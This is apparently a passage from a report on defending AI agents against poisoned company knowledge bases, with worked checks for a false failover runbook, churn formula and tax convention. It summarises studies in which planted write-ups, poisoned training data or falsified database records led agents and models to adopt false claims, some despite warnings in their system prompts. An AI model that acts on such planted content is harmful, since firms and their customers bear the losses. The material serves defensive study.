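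The warnings about sources worked better than the refutations. This is a problem for companies because a false runbook comes from the company's own wiki, which an accurate assessment would probably rate as reliable.

### Where the method breaks down for private facts

Fact-checking starts with choosing which claims to check, because checking everything is impractical. Human fact-checkers often give priority to the claims that could do the most harm. In a company, those claims can look too dull for anyone to forge. For example, every revenue figure may depend on the entry "The orders table holds amounts after tax". A firm should therefore rank entries by what depends on them. In the earlier example, that would put the 50 entries on database failures and published figures first.

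One sentence can also contain several claims. "Switch to the replica only if its lag is below 500 seconds" implies that the switch works, that the agent can measure the lag, and that the firm accepts losing up to 500 seconds of orders. Only the last claim is false, so a checker who confirmed the other two might approve the sentence.

The next step is to find evidence. For public claims, Schlichtkrull suggests searching databases of published fact-checks, because the same falsehoods keep coming back. But nobody has published a fact-check of one firm's lag limit. A search of the firm's own documents will mostly return the entry and its copies, and a web search will return general advice. That advice can be worse than no evidence, because if a firm's reporting week starts on Thursday, a dozen web pages about weeks that start on Monday will seem to refute a true entry.

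The checker then has to judge how reliable the source is. On the open web, this can mean comparing a health agency with a stranger's blog. Entries in a company wiki all come from the same site, though, and the names and approvals attached to them are weak evidence that they are true.

Finally, the system has to reach a verdict. Schlichtkrull notes that an agent needs a defined response for claims with no evidence either way. For private facts, "not enough evidence" will often be the correct verdict. An agent that stops whenever it reaches that verdict can do hardly any work, but ignoring the verdict makes the check useless. Schlichtkrull also adds a step that fact-checkers take for granted, explaining the verdict to the user. A finance director who receives a churn figure of 8.3% should also learn which formula the agent used and whether it found any support for that formula.

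### Accuracy on public claims

Automated systems still make many mistakes on public claims, which should be easier to check. A common benchmark, AVeriTeC, consists of real claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated, each labelled as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave agents instructions based on the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP. Their best result on AVeriTeC was 76.9%, three points higher than the same model's result without the instructions. Each AVeriTeC claim came with documents that contained the relevant evidence among many distractors. On a different set of claims, for which agents had to search the open web, accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 62.9%. In earlier work that they review, agents that had to find their own evidence were right 54.2% to 72.8% of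 the time, and accuracy rose above 81.6% when researchers supplied the evidence.

Money and time aren't the main obstacles to checking entries. With GPT-4o, an older model, each check cost about 7 cents and took 51 seconds. At that rate, checking one claim in each of 10,000 entries would cost about $700 and take 143 hours, or much less time if the checks ran in parallel.

The system that scored 76.9% reached only 47.7% when the four verdicts were weighted equally, so it must do badly on at least some of the rarer ones, which in AVeriTeC are "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". That weakness matters more here than the 76.9% figure. The instructions can also make an agent too strict. When asked whether 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas, an agent found estimates of about 53.5% for a later year but no statistics for the year in question, and declined to support a claim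 that human fact-checkers had accepted.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested the same systems on four collections of claims. The most accurate system on AVeriTeC scored 70.9% there but 37.0% on social media posts about climate. Replacing the retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points. On the climate posts, the same two models were 19 and 24 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than when they judged the claim alone. A stronger commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence.

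A correct verdict can rest on poor evidence, so a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC counted a verdict only if its evidence passed a quality threshold (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner scored 0.33 (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The rules limited entrants to modest hardware and one minute per claim, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. But much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence, and models can't retrieve undocumented decisions.

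### Checking against a store of trusted facts

One way around the search problem is to collect trusted facts in advance. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, tested this in medicine. The researchers had poisoned training data, not a knowledge base, by mixing false medical articles into the text from which their models learned. Their check is still relevant because it examines what a model writes, however the falsehood got there. It works as follows:

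1. GPT-4 reduces a passage to short statements that link two medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease that it may treat.
2. A smaller model looks for the closest match in a graph of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, which other researchers had compiled from medical papers.
3. If the graph doesn't contain the relation, the program treats the statement as false. For a negated statement, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the result.

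The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its accuracy was 78.1%, and its F1 was 0.857. These figures are high partly because harmful passages were common in the test. The figures imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In a knowledge base of 10,000 entries, 10 of them false, the same rates would give 9 correct alarms and about 5,600 false ones.

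When the researchers skipped GPT-4 and tested the matching alone, using statements drawn from the graph and scrambled versions of them, the program judged 99.4% correctly. Most of the errors on passages therefore came from turning prose into statements and from gaps in the graph. A program of this kind can't distinguish a missing fact from a false one. With a sparser graph, which had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, accuracy on passages fell to 69.9%.

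A firm has no ready-made graph of its own rules, and if it built one from its knowledge base, the graph would include the false churn formula. As a much smaller, practical version, the firm could keep a locked list of the values behind its 50 high-risk entries, such as the lag limit and the customer count used for churn, and compare the entries with the list every night. People who edit the wiki should not be able to edit the list. Someone would have to verify each value once, using the kinds of checks described below, and update the list whenever the firm changed a rule.

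The medical researchers also tried simpler remedies on their poisoned models. They added a prompt about following the best evidence, supplied abstracts from medical papers, and trained a model further on sound answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output, but the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result is little evidence about current agents.

### Two studies of agents

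Agents resist false content better when they can check it against independent evidence. Park and colleagues, who planted false write-ups for agents that look for security flaws, told the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available files from claims it could not. In five challenges, the rate at which the agent adopted the false claims fell from 100% to 0%, or about 0% in one case. The false claims concerned outside components, such as the browser Chrome and the database SQLite. The agent labelled them as unsupported, without having to prove them wrong, and based its plan on the source code instead.

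This remedy depends on having a fallback, because an agent that labels the lag limit as unverified still needs a limit.

Park and colleagues also had the agent retrieve and compare several sources. Adoption fell substantially when a correct document was among them, though they give no figures. When no correct document existed, more searching only returned more weak or uncertain material. They warn that an attacker could plant several false sources that agree, but they didn't test this.

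Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second source. With only the false database records, three models accepted the made-up cleaning function in every trial. When the agents could also search the source code, which showed that no such function existed, blind trust fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. Most often, the agents pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation.

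Each model had only 10 trials, and just 8 of GPT-5-mini's were valid, so its 25% represents two trials. Even zero out of 10 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 26%. The second tool also gave an unusually clear answer. In another test, the agent searched work records that didn't mention the supposed protection, reasoned that teams don't track every code change, and kept its false conclusion. An explicit contradiction therefore seems to work much better than a lack of confirmation, which is all that a search for a private rule will usually produce.

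In the same study, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct models to verify all tool responses independently and treat outside data as potentially compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false records.

Differences between the two studies may explain why Park and colleagues' prompt succeeded and the stern prompt did not. Park and colleagues' agent had source code to work from once it set the false claim aside. The models with the stern prompt apparently had only the poisoned database, so they couldn't have verified it independently even when told to. Park and colleagues' prompt also gave a definite task, sorting claims by the evidence for them, while the stern prompt's warning to be careful left the model to decide what that meant. How the false claim was delivered may have mattered too, since models seem to treat a tool's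 output as an observation and a write-up as somebody's opinion. Neither study tried both kinds of prompt with and without a second source, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also found evidence that general suspicion isn't enough. After a model had answered, they asked it to review its evidence critically. Each model doubted the data equally often whether the records were false or clean. The rate was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.7% for GPT-5-mini and 73.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers instead named the suspicious function and asked whether an attacker could have planted it, the models caught 97% to 100% of the false records, but a defender could only ask that question if they already knew which function to suspect.

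### A check for each example entry

The three altered entries need different evidence, because one describes data, one governs an action and one records a convention.

To check the order amounts, a program can take a few hundred orders, look up the card charge for each, and divide it by the amount in the table. At a tax rate of 20%, the ratio is 1.2 if the table excludes tax and 1.0 if it includes tax. The sample must be varied, because tax-exempt customers give a ratio of 1.0 under either convention, and delivery fees or partial refunds distort the ratio. An engineer should also read the code that writes to the table to see whether it saves the amount before or after adding tax.

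This check would miss exceptions outside the sample, such as old orders from a previous checkout system that stored amounts differently. It would probably take an engineer a day to set up and very little time to repeat. The firm also has to give the program access to payment records, which is a risk.

Engineers can check the runbook by rehearsing the switch on a test copy of the database and its replica. They send the test database 40 invented orders a second, slow its connection to the replica until the replica falls behind, shut down the main database, follow the runbook, and count the missing orders. They have to slow the connection itself, because if they only delayed the replica from applying changes, it could still apply everything it had already received, and the test would lose too few orders.

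The choice of lag decides whether the rehearsal reveals anything:

| Lag when the main database fails | True rule (5 seconds) | False rule (500 seconds) | Orders lost if the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Switch | Switch | About 80 |
| 30 seconds | Don't switch | Switch | About 1,200 |
| 499 seconds | Don't switch | Switch | Nearly 20,000 |

The false runbook would pass a rehearsal with a healthy replica, so engineers should test at the most extreme values that a runbook allows. This shows them how many orders the firm would lose, but not how many it has agreed to lose, so a subtler false limit such as 30 seconds could still pass. They can, however, then ask the database's owner "Would you accept losing 20,000 orders?", which is much easier to answer correctly than "Is 500 seconds right?"

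This check takes the most resources of the three, requiring a second set of machines and perhaps two days of engineers' time. The test system also may not behave like the real one under peak load. The check is still worth doing for the few runbooks that could cause serious losses, especially since it also exposes honest mistakes such as commands that no longer work.

An analyst can check the churn formula by recomputing a past month's churn from the raw customer records with both formulas, then comparing the results with the figure the firm published at the time. This only works for a month in which the customer count changed a lot. In the earlier example, the formulas give 10.0% and 8.3%, but if the firm had gained only 100 customers instead of 300, both would give 10.0% and the comparison couldn't show which formula the firm used. The published figure must also come from a report written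 before the suspicious edit, since an agent may have used the false formula in a later report.

This comparison tests the formula against the firm's practice, whereas an attested computation confirms only that a calculation followed the approved formula. The comparison can't rule out that the firm has since chosen a different formula. It also assumes that "lost" is defined correctly. If someone had redefined that word to leave out customers who pause their subscriptions, both results might differ from the report, and the analyst would know that something was wrong but not what. The first comparison might take half a day, and a program could repeat it every month at almost no cost.

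Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose another check that would suit all three entries, though they haven't tested it. A genuine change usually leaves traces in several systems, so a program can look for edits with no matching evidence elsewhere. If the firm really had raised its lag limit to 500 seconds, there should be a ticket, a meeting note or a change to a configuration file. The check would raise many false alarms in a firm that keeps poor records.

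### Why a copy adds nothing

A source that copies a claim from another can't confirm it, so Chen and colleagues, drawing on AFP's guidelines, instruct agents to assess whether sources are independent before comparing them.

Suppose a reviewer thinks an entry is as likely to be true as false, and a typical source confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Each independent confirmation then multiplies the odds that the entry is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

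| Confirmations | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two independent sources | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Two sources, the second copied from the first | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The copy adds nothing because it would agree with the first source whether the claim was true or false. The mere possibility of copying also weakens the evidence. If there is a 50% chance that the second source copied the first, the two confirmations give these odds:

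(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 15.5 to 1

That is a probability of 94%, so the doubt about copying has removed more than half of the benefit of a second source.

The 10% figure describes honest mistakes. An attacker who controls both sources can make them agree every time, even if neither is a copy of the other. The reviewer should therefore ask who could have altered each source, as well as where its author got the information. For a false entry planted by someone who can edit the company wiki, the answers might be:

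| Evidence | Independent of the person who edited the wiki? |
|---|---|
| Another wiki page | No |
| An agent's saved notes | No, if the agent had read the wiki |
| A dashboard | Only if its query doesn't rely on the wiki's definitions |
| The checkout program's code | Yes, unless the same person can change it without review |
| The card company's statement | Yes |
| A report published before the edit | Yes, if the firm stores it where wiki editors can't replace it |

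A determined attacker may be able to alter a second system too. In the case Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, the attacker would have had to add a fake function to the source code as well as to the database. Changing the code requires different permissions and usually a colleague's approval, and it leaves a record. The second source makes the attack harder and riskier, though it often can't rule it out.

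### Acting when no evidence exists

Some claims will remain unresolved. The person who chose the lag limit may be on holiday, and the runbook may be the only record of the decision. When a plan depends mainly on a claim the agent can't verify, Park and colleagues recommend that the agent present the plan as provisional and either look for more evidence or defer to a person.

If a result is provisional, the agent has to say so right beside the figure, because people often copy a figure into a slide without its footnote. For churn, the agent could give both numbers: "8.3% by the formula on the current page, which I could not confirm, or 10.0% by the formula in last year's reports." If both figures lead to the same decision, the finance director can make it now and settle the definition later.

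A firm can limit the damage from an agent's actions without knowing whether the entry is true. It could set a cap, outside the knowledge base, on how many orders an agent may put at risk without a person's approval. With a cap of 1,000 orders and 40 orders arriving each second, the agent could switch without approval only if the lag was 25 seconds or less, regardless of the runbook. Under the false runbook, the worst loss without approval would fall from 20,000 orders to 1,000, which is still five times what the firm had agreed to accept but much easier to recover from. While waiting for approval, the agent could do harmless work such as measuring the lag and estimating the losses.

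Waiting also loses sales. If the agent spends ten minutes trying to reach the database's owner while the shop is down, customers can't place about 24,000 orders. Some customers will come back later, and losing orders that are already paid for is probably worse, but an agent that always waits could cost the firm more than the false rule would. Schlichtkrull describes a similar problem with disaster charities, where donors want to give before reliable information about a new appeal exists. The firm should therefore look for unverified claims in its emergency runbooks when nothing is down and ask the owners about them.

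Asking "What lag limit did we agree on?" makes the owner recall the number, while "Is 500 seconds still right?" invites a quick yes. The person asking should get the owner's contact details from the staff directory rather than from the page, because whoever changed the limit could also have changed the name there. If the owner has left and nobody else remembers the limit, the firm has to choose a new one. Either way, it should record the answer where people who edit the runbook can't change it, so that the next check has independent evidence.
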